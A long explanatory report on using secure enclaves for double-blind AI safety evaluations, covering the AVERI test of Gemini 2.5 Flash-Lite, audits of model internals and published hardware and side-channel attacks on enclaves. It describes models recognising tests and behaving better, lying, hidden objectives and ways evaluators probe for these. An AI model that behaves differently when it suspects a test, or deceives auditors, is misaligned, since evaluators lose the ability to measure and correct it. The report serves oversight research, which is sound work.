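AVERI could have tested the main reason for keeping the prompts secret by also giving the model the public practice prompts and checking whether it behaved better on them. A large gap would have suggested that Google had trained the model on AILuminate's public material, while similar results would have been mildly reassuring. The comparison would have taken little extra computing, but the participants have not published one.

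Asked on X whether Google had paid for the work, Miles Brundage, who heads AVERI, said it took no money. MINT Research adds that AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts free use of several companies' models, including Google DeepMind's.

### What AVERI had to take on trust

Trask and colleagues admit three gaps between the pilot and their own design, and each one made AVERI more dependent on Google.

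The most serious limitation was that AVERI could not check some of the code. Google would have had to rebuild Flash-Lite from open-source parts before the enclave could confirm that all the hidden lines used only permitted operations, and the team judged that too much work for the project. So some of Google's own methods ran in the enclave without inspection or automatic checking. AVERI knew this and accepted it, but it is unclear from the paper whether the Singapore institute did.

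The remaining gaps affect the evidence about which software was running. Google publishes the expected hashes of the operating system, and outsiders have validated Google's build process, but they cannot reproduce a build because each one includes private signing keys. Google's services also signed and checked the attestation report. Under the paper's own description of good practice, no participant should have to trust a central verification service or another participant's verdict.

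These gaps might have let Google read the prompts without colluding with a chip maker, since it owned the cloud, wrote the unchecked code and ran the service that vouched for the software. There is no sign that Google tried to read them, and the arrangement was still much better for AVERI than sending the prompts through an ordinary API. But the announcement by Isaac and colleagues states flatly that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", which is a stronger claim than the technical paper supports.

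In some respects the 2024 rehearsal had the better set-up, as the table shows.

| | 2024 rehearsal | 2026 test by AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, already public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, secret weights |
| Test material | Five rows of a public dataset | Reserve prompts that no model had processed |
| Owner of the cloud | Microsoft, which was not a party to the test | Google, the developer under test |
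| Who checked the attestation | Microsoft and Nvidia | Google |
| Code | Both sides could read all of it, including the model's architecture | Some of Google's code was hidden and unchecked |
| Published measurements | Time taken | None |

The participants have therefore not yet run a trial that combines real secrets, a neutral cloud and fully checked code. Switching to Intel's verification service would be an easy way to close part of this gap. Moving the test to another company's cloud would be harder, because Google would have to trust a competitor's data centre with its weights.

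The security firm CENSUS has examined the same class of Google Cloud machine, with Intel memory encryption and H100 chips. Its *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* reports that the basic attestation and isolation worked as intended, but also describes security weaknesses that need attention. The findings cover the platform but not the Gemini software or PySyft. The main account of the pilot is a joint paper, and 15 of its 30 authors list Google as an employer.

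### Larger models

Trask and colleagues call Flash-Lite "frontier-class", which is generous. Google introduced it as the fastest and cheapest model in the Gemini 2.5 family. It was behind Google's own best model from the start and had been generally available for 13 months when the pilot was announced, so it hardly meets Brundage and colleagues' limit of one year behind the state of the art. Brundage is an author of both papers.

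Google also risked little, because it exposed the weights of an inexpensive model, on its own cloud, in a test it had helped to design. The test showed for the first time that a large developer's legal and security staff can agree to such an arrangement, but it does not show that a developer would put its best unreleased model into an enclave on hardware that somebody else controls.

The best models would not fit on the pilot's hardware. At 16 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 2,000 GB, which would fill the memory of 25 H100s and leave no room for prompts. The chips would have to exchange data constantly, and the enclave would have to protect every link between them. In 2024 Trask and colleagues warned that the timing of this traffic could reveal details of the model. Their next goal is to run tests on clusters of H100s and the newer B200s, using software that hides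 the model's architecture.

The trials also don't show how much slower such a cluster would be. Both papers put the slowdown from protection at under 5%, but in the 2026 paper that figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia article, and neither team reports measuring it. They could have measured it by running the same prompts on the same machine with the protection switched off. Nvidia's figure is believable for one chip, which exchanges little data with the rest of the machine, but less so for a model spread over dozens of chips, which must exchange more.

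### Agents, inner workings and repeated tests

The pilots tested only the simplest kind of evaluation, in which a model receives a text and returns an answer. AVERI saw the answers but not what happened inside the model. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave services, describes enclaves as a place where auditors and labs can work together. The think tank Pour Demain has used an enclave for a white-box experiment.

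Tests of AI agents would put more strain on the procedure. An agent works in many steps and uses tools, for example to edit files and run programs. An enclave must restrict outgoing messages to protect the secrets, so the evaluator would have to bring the whole test environment inside, including any websites or computers the agent needs. Both sides would then have much more code to review, and review is already the part that takes up people's time.

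Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make tests of very capable models safer. They suggest that if a model tampered with its weights or its test software, the hashes would stop matching and the machine would halt. But the hashes they describe record each layer of software as it loads. Detecting a change made after loading would require continuing to take measurements while the model runs, which the pilot did not test.

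The main practical benefit of an enclave for evaluators is that it should let them reuse prompts. If the prompts stay secret, MLCommons can use them again to test next year's model, or a competitor's, and compare the results fairly. Neither pilot reused prompts in this way. The participants have not said whether the prompts went back into the reserve after AVERI's test. Whether they did would be a good indication of how far MLCommons trusts the enclave.

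Repeating a trial might also shorten the negotiations, because the two sides could reuse their contracts and the code they have already approved. This would save less time if every new model came with new serving software that the evaluator had to review from scratch. Running the same prompts on a second developer's model, and timing the preparation, would provide the first real evidence on both points.

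## Can auditors study a model's inner workings without receiving its weights?

In the Gemini test, AVERI could read the model's answers but not the activations that produced them. Many evaluators want access to a model's internals, but developers fear that this would let outsiders copy the model or learn how they built it. An enclave could in principle run the evaluator's analysis alongside the weights and release only the results. Whether such a system is worth building depends partly on how much access to internals improves an audit.

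### How much access an audit needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* set out the standard case for deeper access in 2024. Evaluators who can only prompt a model learn little about how it will behave on unusual inputs or why it fails. With the weights, they can use gradients to search for prompts that defeat the safeguards, or look for signs of deception in the activations. They can also retrain the model briefly to check whether it still has dangerous knowledge despite its safety training.

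An early rebuttal, mathbabe's *black box auditing is fine* (2024), rejects all five limitations that the 2024 paper lists. The blogger's company audits algorithms by their inputs and outputs, so the blogger has a commercial interest in that conclusion. But the paper surveyed methods without measuring how much each extra level of access improves an audit.

A 2025 experiment supported the case for giving auditors more than API access. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams of auditors to find it. The teams with the weights and training data succeeded, and the team limited to an API failed (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). The result doesn't show which kind of access mattered. Auditors can find a hidden objective in training data without studying activations, and an enclave that exposed only activations would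 not give them that data.

Goyal and colleagues then measured the value of access more directly. They simulated auditors with probes, small neural networks that each learn one audit task, and varied three resources. The first was the probe's access to the target model. Probes started with only the model's answer, then got its raw score or word probabilities, and then the activations of one layer after another, working back from the output. The other two resources were the number of queries and the size of the probe, which represented the auditor's computing power.

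| Task | Models under audit | Queries | Probe size (adjustable numbers) | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | More queries and a larger probe |
| Detect a swapped response | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 | Deeper access |
| Detect lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 | Access to a single layer |

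The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, so an auditor can estimate it from the model's answers alone. With reasonably large probes, extra queries reduced the error in the estimate by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. On this kind of question, the evidence favours mathbabe's view.

In the second task, a dishonest developer returned the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. The researchers scored each probe on how well it separated swapped responses from honest ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes that saw only a yes-or-no answer stayed at about 0.5 however many queries they had. Averaged over all query and probe sizes, access to the raw score behind the answer raised the result by 0.08, the layer nearest the output raised it by another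 0.06, and the layer nearest the input by another 0.05. Probes therefore needed more than the yes-or-no answer to beat guessing, but even with full access they averaged only about 0.7.

An enclave can prevent this kind of cheating more directly. If the evaluator can read the code that passes prompts to the model, they can use the attestation report to confirm that this code ran, so the developer cannot swap the input. This protection would have been incomplete in AVERI's test because some of Google's code ran unchecked.

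For the third task, the researchers trained probes to recognise lies in conversations from Liars' Bench, an existing dataset, in which four language models had been told either to answer truthfully or to deceive. Access to the activations nearest the output raised the average score by 0.13, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 conversations and no activations, the probes scored 0.90, close to the 0.92 they reached with 100 conversations and one layer. With 3,000 conversations and one layer, they scored 0.98. A developer that refuses to expose any activations could therefore let an auditor run thirty times as many queries, with only a small loss of accuracy, at least on lies like these.

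The probes did much worse on lies unlike those in their training data, such as a model denying that it knows the answer to a dangerous question. With every layer and all the data, their average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new kinds, and on one kind it was close to chance. Deeper access sometimes lowered the score on new kinds, probably because the probes had learned details specific to their training examples. An auditor looking for deception in a real model doesn't know in advance what kind to expect, so 0.67 is a better guide than 0.99 to how well such a probe would work.

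These experiments leave out the most intrusive methods. The probes read activations without changing them, and Goyal and colleagues did not test access to gradients, weights or training data. They also trained the probes on labelled examples of lies, which a real auditor would have to produce first.

Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for developers, wants access for a reason that the three tasks do not cover. Models increasingly notice when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. Sometimes a model writes in its reasoning that it suspects a test, and a black-box evaluator may be able to read this, but sometimes the suspicion shows up only in the activations. Evaluators can respond by steering the model, which means changing its activations while it runs. They look for a pattern of activations that appears when the model treats a prompt as a test, suppress it,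 and check whether the behaviour gets worse. Apollo cites the assessment of Anthropic's Mythos Preview as an example. Evaluators cannot steer a model without access to its activations, however many prompts they run.

### Studying activations inside an enclave

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) treated deeper testing and its security as a single problem. Farrell worked at Pour Demain, the Brussels think tank behind the white-box experiment mentioned earlier, and Tlaie later joined it. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes the design that Pour Demain went on to propose. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, the company whose enclave platform Pour Demain used.

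As in the Gemini test, both sides bring their secrets into an enclave, but here the auditor can also ask for four kinds of analysis:

- Capturing activations at chosen layers as the model runs.
- Steering, as in the tests that Apollo wants.
- Reading input gradients, which show which words of the prompt affected the output most.
- Tracing expert routing. Many large models divide some of their weights into groups called experts and use only a few for each token, and this analysis records which ones.

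Controls on outgoing data then limit and monitor what the auditor can take away. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, which closely resembles Pour Demain's proposal, calls for a standard interface between the auditor's code and the model that would expose useful signals but not raw weights. The paper also describes three ways to deploy the system, in each of which the parties must trust different people. Its stated targets include capabilities that a model conceals and hazardous knowledge that a developer has tried to remove.

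Pour Demain's four kinds of analysis do not include retraining, although it is one of the most direct ways to find such knowledge. In principle, the enclave could retrain a temporary copy of the model, test it and destroy it, and the auditor would receive only the answers. That would need much more memory and computing time, and the developer would have to be sure that the retrained copy, which might have no safeguards left, could never leave the enclave.

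Exploratory work is also harder to approve in advance. A safety test can run as one program that both sides have read, but people who study a model's inner workings usually look at one result before deciding what to try next. The hashes in an attestation report identify the software at launch and cannot cover commands that an auditor types later. *INTCC* (2026), a framework for interactive work in enclaves, therefore treats the person typing the commands as a possible adversary, even when the hardware works perfectly. It also assumes that this person wants to hide the work from whoever checks it, including the owner of the data. In an audit, the developer would want to approve each command and the auditor would want to keep each one private, so the problem of mutual privacy would recur with every command.

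### What the tools cost in speed

Pour Demain tried the approach on GLM-5.1, an open-weight Chinese model with about 744 billion weights, running on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. It used *vLLM-Lens*, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute that captures and steers activations in very large models. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, turning on the enclave's protection slowed GLM-5.1 by 33.4% with the tool attached and by 6.7% without it. For a second model, which they do not name, the figures were 38.3% and 11.1%.

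The extra overhead comes from traffic between the computer's main processor and the GPU. Normally the processor sends the GPU hundreds of instructions for each token. To avoid this, the serving software records the sequence once and replays it with a single instruction per token. The study tool copies out activations with small pieces of code that run on the processor between layers, and replaying the recording skips this code. So the tool has to switch the recording off, and the processor goes back to sending each instruction separately. Inside an enclave, the processor also has to encrypt this traffic, so the protection adds more overhead when there are more messages.

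The engineers checked this explanation by switching off the recording without attaching the tool. The enclave then slowed the second model by 33.1%, most of the 38.3% slowdown. Future versions of the tool could keep the recording for all layers except those under study.

The percentages don't include the slowdown from the tool itself. In the timings for the second model, a normal run took 0.445 seconds without protection. Attaching the tool raised that to 1.567 seconds, and switching on the enclave raised it to 2.168 seconds. Studying the model inside an enclave therefore took almost five times as long as running it normally, but most of the extra time came from the tool and would have arisen on any computer. At that rate, the run of 1,000 long answers would take one GPU about twelve hours instead of two and a half. That is a smaller obstacle for an auditor than the weeks of legal work and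 code review that may come first.

The slowdown from the enclave will probably be larger on newer chips. Phala, another enclave company, reports that the same serving software lost about 10% of its speed on one Nvidia chip and about 26% on the much faster B300. Faster chips shorten the calculation but not the encrypted transfers, so the transfers take up a larger share of the total time.

The measurements come mostly from organisations with an interest in the technology. OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026) also gives an overhead of 5 to 7% for a model with 744 billion weights, but no figure with study tools attached. It notes that Tlaie, who did the research at Pour Demain, has led OpenMined's work on AI audits since September. The figures with tools therefore come only from the Tinfoil engineers, though their timings are detailed enough for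 others to repeat. The protection of secret weights is less well tested. GLM-5.1's weights are public, so the trial put no secrets at risk, and McCann-Sayles and Verma do not report any attempt to smuggle weights past the controls.

### What can leak through the results

Developers most fear that an auditor will copy the weights out a piece at a time. A limit on outgoing data makes this very slow. At one byte per weight, GLM-5.1 takes up 744 GB, so an auditor who could export 10 MB a day would need 74,400 days, or about 204 years, to copy it. In an audit of 20 working days, the length the EU Code suggests for most evaluations, the auditor could export 200 MB, about 0.03% of the model. A hundred auditors working together with separate allowances could copy it in about two years, so the limit should apply to everyone's exports combined.

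Reading activations can reveal weights exactly, but the auditor still has to export them, so the same arithmetic applies. Suppose part of a layer multiplies two incoming numbers by secret weights, 3 and 4, and adds the products. An auditor who uses steering to set the incoming numbers to 1 and 0 will read 3, and with 0 and 1 will read 4. The same method would recover a larger table of weights one column at a time. In a model whose layers are 6,000 numbers wide, a single table can hold 36 million weights, and exporting them at one byte each would use up nearly four days of the allowance. The whole model contains the equivalent of about 20,000 such tables.

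Secrets about the model's design take up much less space than its weights. The length of one activation list shows how wide the layers are, the list of places where an auditor may capture activations shows how many layers there are, and expert routing shows how many experts there are. All of this fits in a few dozen bytes, so no workable limit on data volume would keep it from leaking. Improvements in architecture are worth nearly as much to rivals as the weights, so a developer might reasonably worry more about leaking these details than about leaking the 744 GB of weights.

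The interface can hide some of these facts by changing the form of the data. In their lie-detection experiment, Goyal and colleagues averaged the activations over each reply, compressed them into 256 numbers, and identified layers by relative depth, such as 97% of the way through the model. They did this partly to keep the probes small, but an enclave that did the same would conceal the model's width and number of layers.

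Input gradients help an auditor search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. A successful prompt may be only a paragraph long and may also work on the public product. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists weaponisation by adversaries as a risk of outside access, alongside theft and tampering. If a developer restricts what the auditor can export tightly enough to block such prompts, it also hides the flaws it asked the auditor to find. It therefore has to rely on the auditor to report the prompts privately and store them securely.

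Exported activations can also expose the auditor's secret questions, because an attacker can reconstruct prompts from them, as in the trial that split a model between an enclave and an ordinary GPU. If the developer's security staff inspect every file before it leaves, they may learn those questions. The two sides therefore need rules that the enclave can apply by itself, such as a maximum file size and a fixed format, but automatic checks will miss some leaks that a person would notice.

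### Limits, noise and summaries

The export limit restricts how much detail the auditor can take out. Activations usually take two bytes each, so in a model 6,000 numbers wide, a single layer produces 12 MB during an answer of 1,000 tokens, more than the daily limit of 10 MB. An auditor who wants to study thousands of answers has to do most of the analysis inside the enclave and choose in advance what to keep. The table shows how this choice changes the exposure of both the auditor and the developer.

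| What leaves the enclave | Size | What the developer reveals | What the auditor gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activations from one layer, for one answer of 1,000 tokens | 12 MB | The layer's width and a detailed record of its work | Little for this answer, but coverage of other answers |
| A 256-number summary of each of 3,000 answers | 1.5 MB | Broad patterns in how the model represents text | Detail about individual words |
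| A probe's yes-or-no verdict on each of 3,000 answers | 375 bytes | Very little | Evidence of why the probe decided as it did |
| One score, to one decimal place | 2 bytes | Almost nothing | Knowledge of which answers the probe flagged |

The second row shows how much data Goyal and colleagues' largest lie-detection probes received from one layer. That amount is well under one day's allowance, so a strict limit would not prevent this kind of audit.

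Random noise can obscure the exported numbers, as differential privacy does with scores, but it also makes small differences harder for the auditor to detect. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, an auditor looking for a difference of 0.1 between honest and dishonest answers would have to average 2,500 readings to reduce the noise to 0.02. A thief can average too, so the enclave has to count and limit repeated requests. Noise does not hide the length of a list, and differential privacy protects developers less than it protects evaluators. Its usual guarantee hides the effect of one record among many, which suits a secret prompt, but a thief wants the weights as a whole.

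Releasing only totals and averages protects the developer best, provided that each covers enough prompts. An average over one prompt and one activation is just that activation, so the enclave needs a minimum group size. It also has to check new requests against earlier ones, because an auditor could recover an activation by comparing two averages that differ by one prompt.

An auditor who receives only summaries loses the chance to notice anything unexpected. For example, a probe might detect the kinds of lies it was trained on but miss others, and nobody outside the enclave could tell from its overall score. The auditor can reduce this risk by bringing several kinds of known lies into the enclave and requesting a separate score for each, which adds only a few bytes to the export.

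Auditors could also explore freely on an open-weight model, then bring a finished program to the secret one. The developer would approve one fixed piece of code, which avoids the problem of unapproved commands. But models differ in ways that make this unreliable. For three of the four language models that Goyal and colleagues studied, nearly all the benefit came from the activations closest to the output, while on Mistral's model the probes kept improving as they read deeper layers. Probes that read only the replies scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. An auditor who had worked out the method on Gemma might request too little access to a model like Mistral's, and would have to negotiate again after seeing the first results.

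## What could break the secrecy or the result of an enclave test?

Limits on what an auditor can export are useless if someone can break into the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote an industry consortium's aim for the technology, which is to make it economically or logically unviable for whoever controls the machine to spy on a program while it runs. By that standard, an enclave is secure enough when breaking it costs more than the secrets inside are worth. A frontier model is worth far more than most test prompts, so it needs a stronger enclave.

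Research published since October 2025 describes several ways that whoever runs the machine could break the guarantee alone. Trask and colleagues say that breaking it would take collusion between the cloud company and the chip maker.

### The chip maker and its closed layers

Flaws in an enclave's lowest layers expose every customer at once, and reviewers keep finding them. In 2025 Google and Intel reviewed TDX, the Intel enclave technology that the Gemini tests used. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports one flaw that let the host's software take over an enclave completely and four that could leak confidential memory from the Intel module that manages enclaves. New features had added 34,862 lines of code to that module since its first version. Intel had fixed all five by the time the report came out in February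 2026, and Google found no sign that anyone had used them against its customers.

The reviewers could read the module's source code, but not that of MCHECK, a complex component that checks the machine's configuration. Earlier reviews by Google and Microsoft had also found vulnerabilities. So there is good evidence that Intel repairs the flaws people report, but only weak evidence about how many remain.

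Nvidia's part is harder to examine because the company has published so little about it. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, had to intercept messages between the H100's components to work out how the chip protects data. They also scanned its control registers, which hold its settings, from outside the enclave. Protection hid nearly all of them, but 1,042 locations still returned data, and no public document explains what most of them are for. This may be harmless, but only Nvidia can confirm that.

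Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies, which could matter to another country's safety institute if it wanted to bring in classified prompts.

### Someone with access to the machine

Trask and colleagues write that a cloud company could not recover an enclave's data even by physically inspecting the memory. Ten months before Google announced its tests, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University had come close to doing that. Their attack, TEE.fail, uses a device that monitors the traffic between a server's processor and its memory and costs under $1,000 to build, according to The Hacker News (2025). The traffic is encrypted, but the same data always produces the same encrypted text, as Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* explains. The researchers used those repetitions to recover secret keys from Intel and AMD processors.

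Researchers have extracted the keys that sign attestation reports from fully updated machines. With such a key, someone can pass off an unprotected computer as a genuine enclave running the agreed program. The researchers forged an Intel report with nonsensical hashes, and it still passed at Intel's highest trust level, according to the forum review *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

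The researchers also used the stolen keys to get past Nvidia's protection and run AI programs without an enclave. They did not have to open the GPU, because Nvidia's protection relies on the processor's enclave to set it up. Gu and colleagues note that whoever controls that enclave effectively controls the GPU too.

The vendors do not plan to fix this. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says its enclaves are not designed to defend against physical attacks, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. Intel adds that it published the limits of its memory encryption in 2021, and that users should know how well the machines they rely on are physically protected.

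In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described a cheaper device, a small circuit board that makes some writes to memory disappear, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. Current server enclaves can check that data is properly encrypted, but not that it is up to date. On Intel machines, the researchers took control of a protected enclave and forged its attestation report. The effect on AMD machines was more limited. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* puts the price of the board at under $200 and says a simple software patch won't fix the problem.

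Both attacks require physical access to the server, and cloud data centres keep strangers out. There is no evidence that TEE.fail has been used outside the laboratory. Protection against physical attack therefore depends on the host's locks, guards and staff, which an attestation report doesn't describe. The report also doesn't record an extra circuit board, because its hashes cover only software.

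Physical attacks are a bigger problem for developers than for most evaluators. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report that defines five levels of security for model weights, the top two meant to withstand attackers such as state-backed hacking groups. For those levels, RAND strongly recommends enclaves that protect against physical attacks, which Intel and AMD exclude from the protection their enclaves offer. A developer that follows RAND's advice should hesitate to put its best model into an enclave in a building it does not control.

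### Flaws that need no screwdriver

Other attacks work through software alone. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that a host could make an AMD processor treat an enclave's protections as set up when they were not. The host could then read and change the enclave's memory and forge its reports. In September, XCA's *Mior* (2026) made public a second weakness of this kind in AMD's chips. AMD's own firmware fix was dated 12 August, but The Hacker News (2026) reports that AMD planned to send server makers the matching platform firmware only in December. An evaluator could have had good reason to trust an AMD machine that autumn and still been exposed.

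Patches work against flaws of this sort because an evaluator can refuse any machine whose firmware is too old. Trask and colleagues explain that the firmware version is tied to the key that signs the report, so an unpatched machine cannot pass as a patched one. That check does not protect against TEE.fail, which took keys from machines that were already up to date.

The connection to the enclave is another weak point. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines an encrypted connection with an attestation report. The report shows which software is running but not where the machine is. An attacker can divert the connection, so the user checks a genuine server and then encrypts data for a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the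 report to the connection, and none prevented this.

The affected systems include Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp. It is not known whether the diversion would work against the software in the Gemini tests, but the diversion weakens the assurance that a public key inside the attestation report is supposed to give.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gets | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
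| Flaws in the Google and Intel review | Control of the host's software | In the worst case, the whole enclave (Intel) | Fixed by February 2026 |
| TEE.fail | Physical access to the server | Signing keys (Intel and AMD) and a way round Nvidia's protection | None planned by Intel or AMD |
| DDRop | Control of the host's software and brief physical access | Control of the enclave and forged reports (Intel), less on AMD | No simple software patch |
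| Mior | Control of the host's software, including its start-up firmware | Enclave memory and forged reports (AMD) | Firmware updates from August to December 2026 |
| Attested TLS diversion | A way to redirect the user's connection | Data meant for a genuine enclave | No tested fix worked |

### Secrets that show in patterns and timing

An attacker may be able to recover prompts from an enclave without decrypting anything. Before a language model processes a prompt, a program called the tokenizer splits the text into fragments and looks each one up in a table. The host of an Intel enclave cannot read the table, but it may be able to tell which parts the tokenizer accesses and guess the text from them. *OTRO* (2026) describes an attack called TDXRay that used this information to reconstruct users' prompts with over 90% similarity while all the enclave's memory stayed encrypted.

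This leak is close to the worst case for a double-blind test because it exposes the evaluator's prompts to the host. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) replies that programmers can prevent it inside the enclave by following Intel's guidance to write software whose memory use does not depend on the secret. That is a fair answer, but it makes whoever writes the model-serving software responsible for preventing the leak. In the Gemini tests that was Google, and AVERI could not check all of Google's code. Trask and colleagues don't discuss the leak.

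The Google and Intel review excluded attacks of this type. *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey from May 2026, says that researchers have not yet systematically studied what language models leak through their memory access patterns inside enclaves.

Traffic between chips leaks more information. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 encrypts the contents of its commands but leaves much of the surrounding information readable, such as which command comes next in the queue. A host could use this to follow the GPU's activity and possibly to repeat or drop commands. Large transfers also take measurably longer than small ones, so their timing can reveal their size.

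A model too big for one GPU sends activations between GPUs. The links between H100s are unencrypted because encryption would slow them down. An attacker can often rebuild prompts from activations, as the earlier trial with a split model showed, so the H100 cluster that Trask and colleagues want to use next would need another way to protect its links. Gu and colleagues expected Nvidia to add encryption in the next generation, which includes the B200.

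VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. That should hide what the chips send one another, but an observer could still see the amount and timing of the traffic. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts (the "experts") for each token, the pattern of traffic may depend on the prompt. Nobody has yet published a test of how much an observer could learn about the prompt from this pattern.

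### When the developer owns the cloud

Enclaves divide control among the cloud provider that runs the chip, the manufacturer that secures it and the customer who controls the data, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). In the Gemini tests, however, Google ran the chip, owned half the data, and signed and checked the attestation report.

Most attacks in the table need control of the host's software or physical access to the server, and an outside thief would struggle to get either. Google had both, and it also had the most obvious use for the prompts. Its staff know these attacks well. One of them, Daniel Moghimi, worked on the TDX review and co-wrote the TDXRay and DDRop papers.

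He and his colleagues published those findings, which is also some evidence of good faith. Google also had practical reasons not to read AVERI's prompts. It would have had to mount a real attack on its own machine, which would probably have involved data-centre technicians, cloud engineers and somebody on the Gemini team who wanted the result. Any of them might have refused or told someone. Google would have gained only some prompts about hazards that its own safety staff already test for, and getting caught would have damaged a cloud business that sells this same protection to banks and hospitals.

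An evaluator can also put an invented name or fact into a few prompts and check whether the developer's later models can reproduce it. This would detect only training on the prompts, so it would miss a company that just read them. Training on a few copies might also go undetected, since small models in the contamination experiments gained almost nothing from ten copies of a test.

If AVERI had also checked the attestation itself or through Intel, Google would have had to forge the evidence, which is much harder than having its own service approve a false report. Swidowski and colleagues, most of them Google security staff, say that customers may delegate verification to a service like Google's or Intel's but remain responsible for the decision to trust it. Adding verifiers doesn't protect against a stolen signing key, however, because the same forged evidence would convince them all.

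A neutral host would do more, because the developer, which has a motive to tamper, would no longer control the machine. But the developer's weights would then be in a third party's data centre, exposed to the physical attacks that chip makers exclude from their security guarantees. Letting the evaluator host the enclave would be even worse for the developer, because the evaluator would have unlimited, unsupervised physical access to a server containing the weights.

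Intel suggests that owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates those machines present. An evaluator could then insist on a server in a particular data centre and detect a report signed in somebody's laboratory instead. With a neutral host, this check would tie the test to a building where neither side works. In the Gemini tests, it would only have confirmed that the server belonged to Google. The two sides could also agree to keep the server in a locked cage with cameras that both can watch, though no published trial has done this.

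### A secure test can still give a misleading score

A valid signature on an attestation report certifies that the agreed program ran. If that program is a poor test, the score can be misleading even though the signature is valid.

A developer can get an inflated score by testing many variants of a model and publishing only the best result. Trask and colleagues cite a study in which one leading developer did this with 27 private variants on a public leaderboard. If all 27 were equally good and each faced a fresh set of 1,000 prompts, luck would typically move each score by about 1.4 percentage points, and the best score would be nearly 3 points too high on average. A double-blind test offers some protection because nothing runs without the evaluator's approval. The evaluator therefore knows how many variants were tested, but readers of the published score will know only if the evaluator tells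 them.

Hiding the prompts from the developer does not stop the model from recognising them as tests, because the model has to read them. If a model gives harmful answers to 10% of dangerous requests but recognises half of them as tests and refuses those, the evaluator will measure 5%. Prompts that experts write to be clear and easy to grade may be easy to tell apart from the muddled requests of real users. A developer can also train a model on AILuminate's public practice prompts so that it behaves well on anything in that style, without ever seeing a secret prompt. Evaluators can look for such effects by steering the model's activations, which the Gemini tests did not allow, or by disguising some prompts as ordinary work.

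Weak questions are the other problem, because outsiders can't search AILuminate's reserve prompts for faults like those in SWE-bench Verified or check how AVERI's staff graded the answers. A developer that gets a bad score on a secret test can't examine the questions either, so it has an easy excuse to dismiss the result.

There are partial remedies. An evaluator could publish its prompts once it retires them, so that scientists can judge old results, unless the prompts describe how to make weapons. It could also let a second evaluator read the prompts under the same confidentiality rules. Or two institutes could each write a secret test of the same hazard and compare results. If the results agreed closely, faults in one set of questions would be an unlikely explanation, but the model might still have recognised both tests.

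### The evaluator's own security

A thief may find it easier to steal the prompts from the evaluator than from the enclave. Before the test, the prompts are on the computers of the evaluator and the people who wrote them. In the AVERI test, the answers also went back to AVERI's staff. If the model gave a dangerous answer, for example about biological weapons, the enclave no longer protected that answer once AVERI decrypted it. Many evaluators are small nonprofits, and few can afford a security team like a large developer's.

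Poor security at the evaluator also puts the developer at risk. Someone who took over a programmer's workstation there could plant code in the grading software that goes into the enclave alongside the weights. The developer should catch the planted code in review, but review is weakest for code the evaluator has hidden.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe precautions that either side could adopt. The service that releases a decryption key can stay offline except during a test and log every use. Once the parties retire an enclave program, they should revoke its right to receive keys. Otherwise, an attacker could start the old version, exploit a flaw that has since become public, and collect the secrets. A thief can also copy encrypted files and wait for a way to decrypt them. Model weights lose much of their commercial value within a few years, but a recipe for a pathogen stays dangerous,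 so later decryption is a greater concern for evaluators with the most hazardous prompts.

### Compared with a promise

Under a zero-retention agreement, an engineer who turns on the wrong log can accidentally put the prompts into a training set, and the evaluator would probably never find out. This is a reasonable fear, since at least one model in the contamination studies was trained on a whole test by mistake. An enclave, even one in the developer's own cloud, removes nearly all of this risk because the prompts never appear in readable form outside it and so cannot end up in an ordinary log.

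If the only safeguard is a contract, deliberate cheating is easy to do and hard to prove. With an enclave, a cheat has to prepare an attack, involve other people and perhaps install hardware, but current attacks are cheap enough that a determined company with its own data centre could manage one. Evaluators therefore still need a contract, which should forbid attempts to open the enclave, require the host to log every visit to the server, and oblige both sides to report newly discovered flaws that affect the test.

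The comparison also depends on how sensitive the evaluator's prompts are. An evaluator who would send only mild prompts through an API might trust an enclave with much more sensitive ones, and a successful attack on the enclave would then do more damage than a developer's broken promise about the mild ones. For a set of reserve prompts like AVERI's, an enclave on Google's cloud is clearly safer than relying on Google's word alone. A government with classified material on biological weapons should want a host that neither it nor the developer owns, and its own staff to check the attestation.

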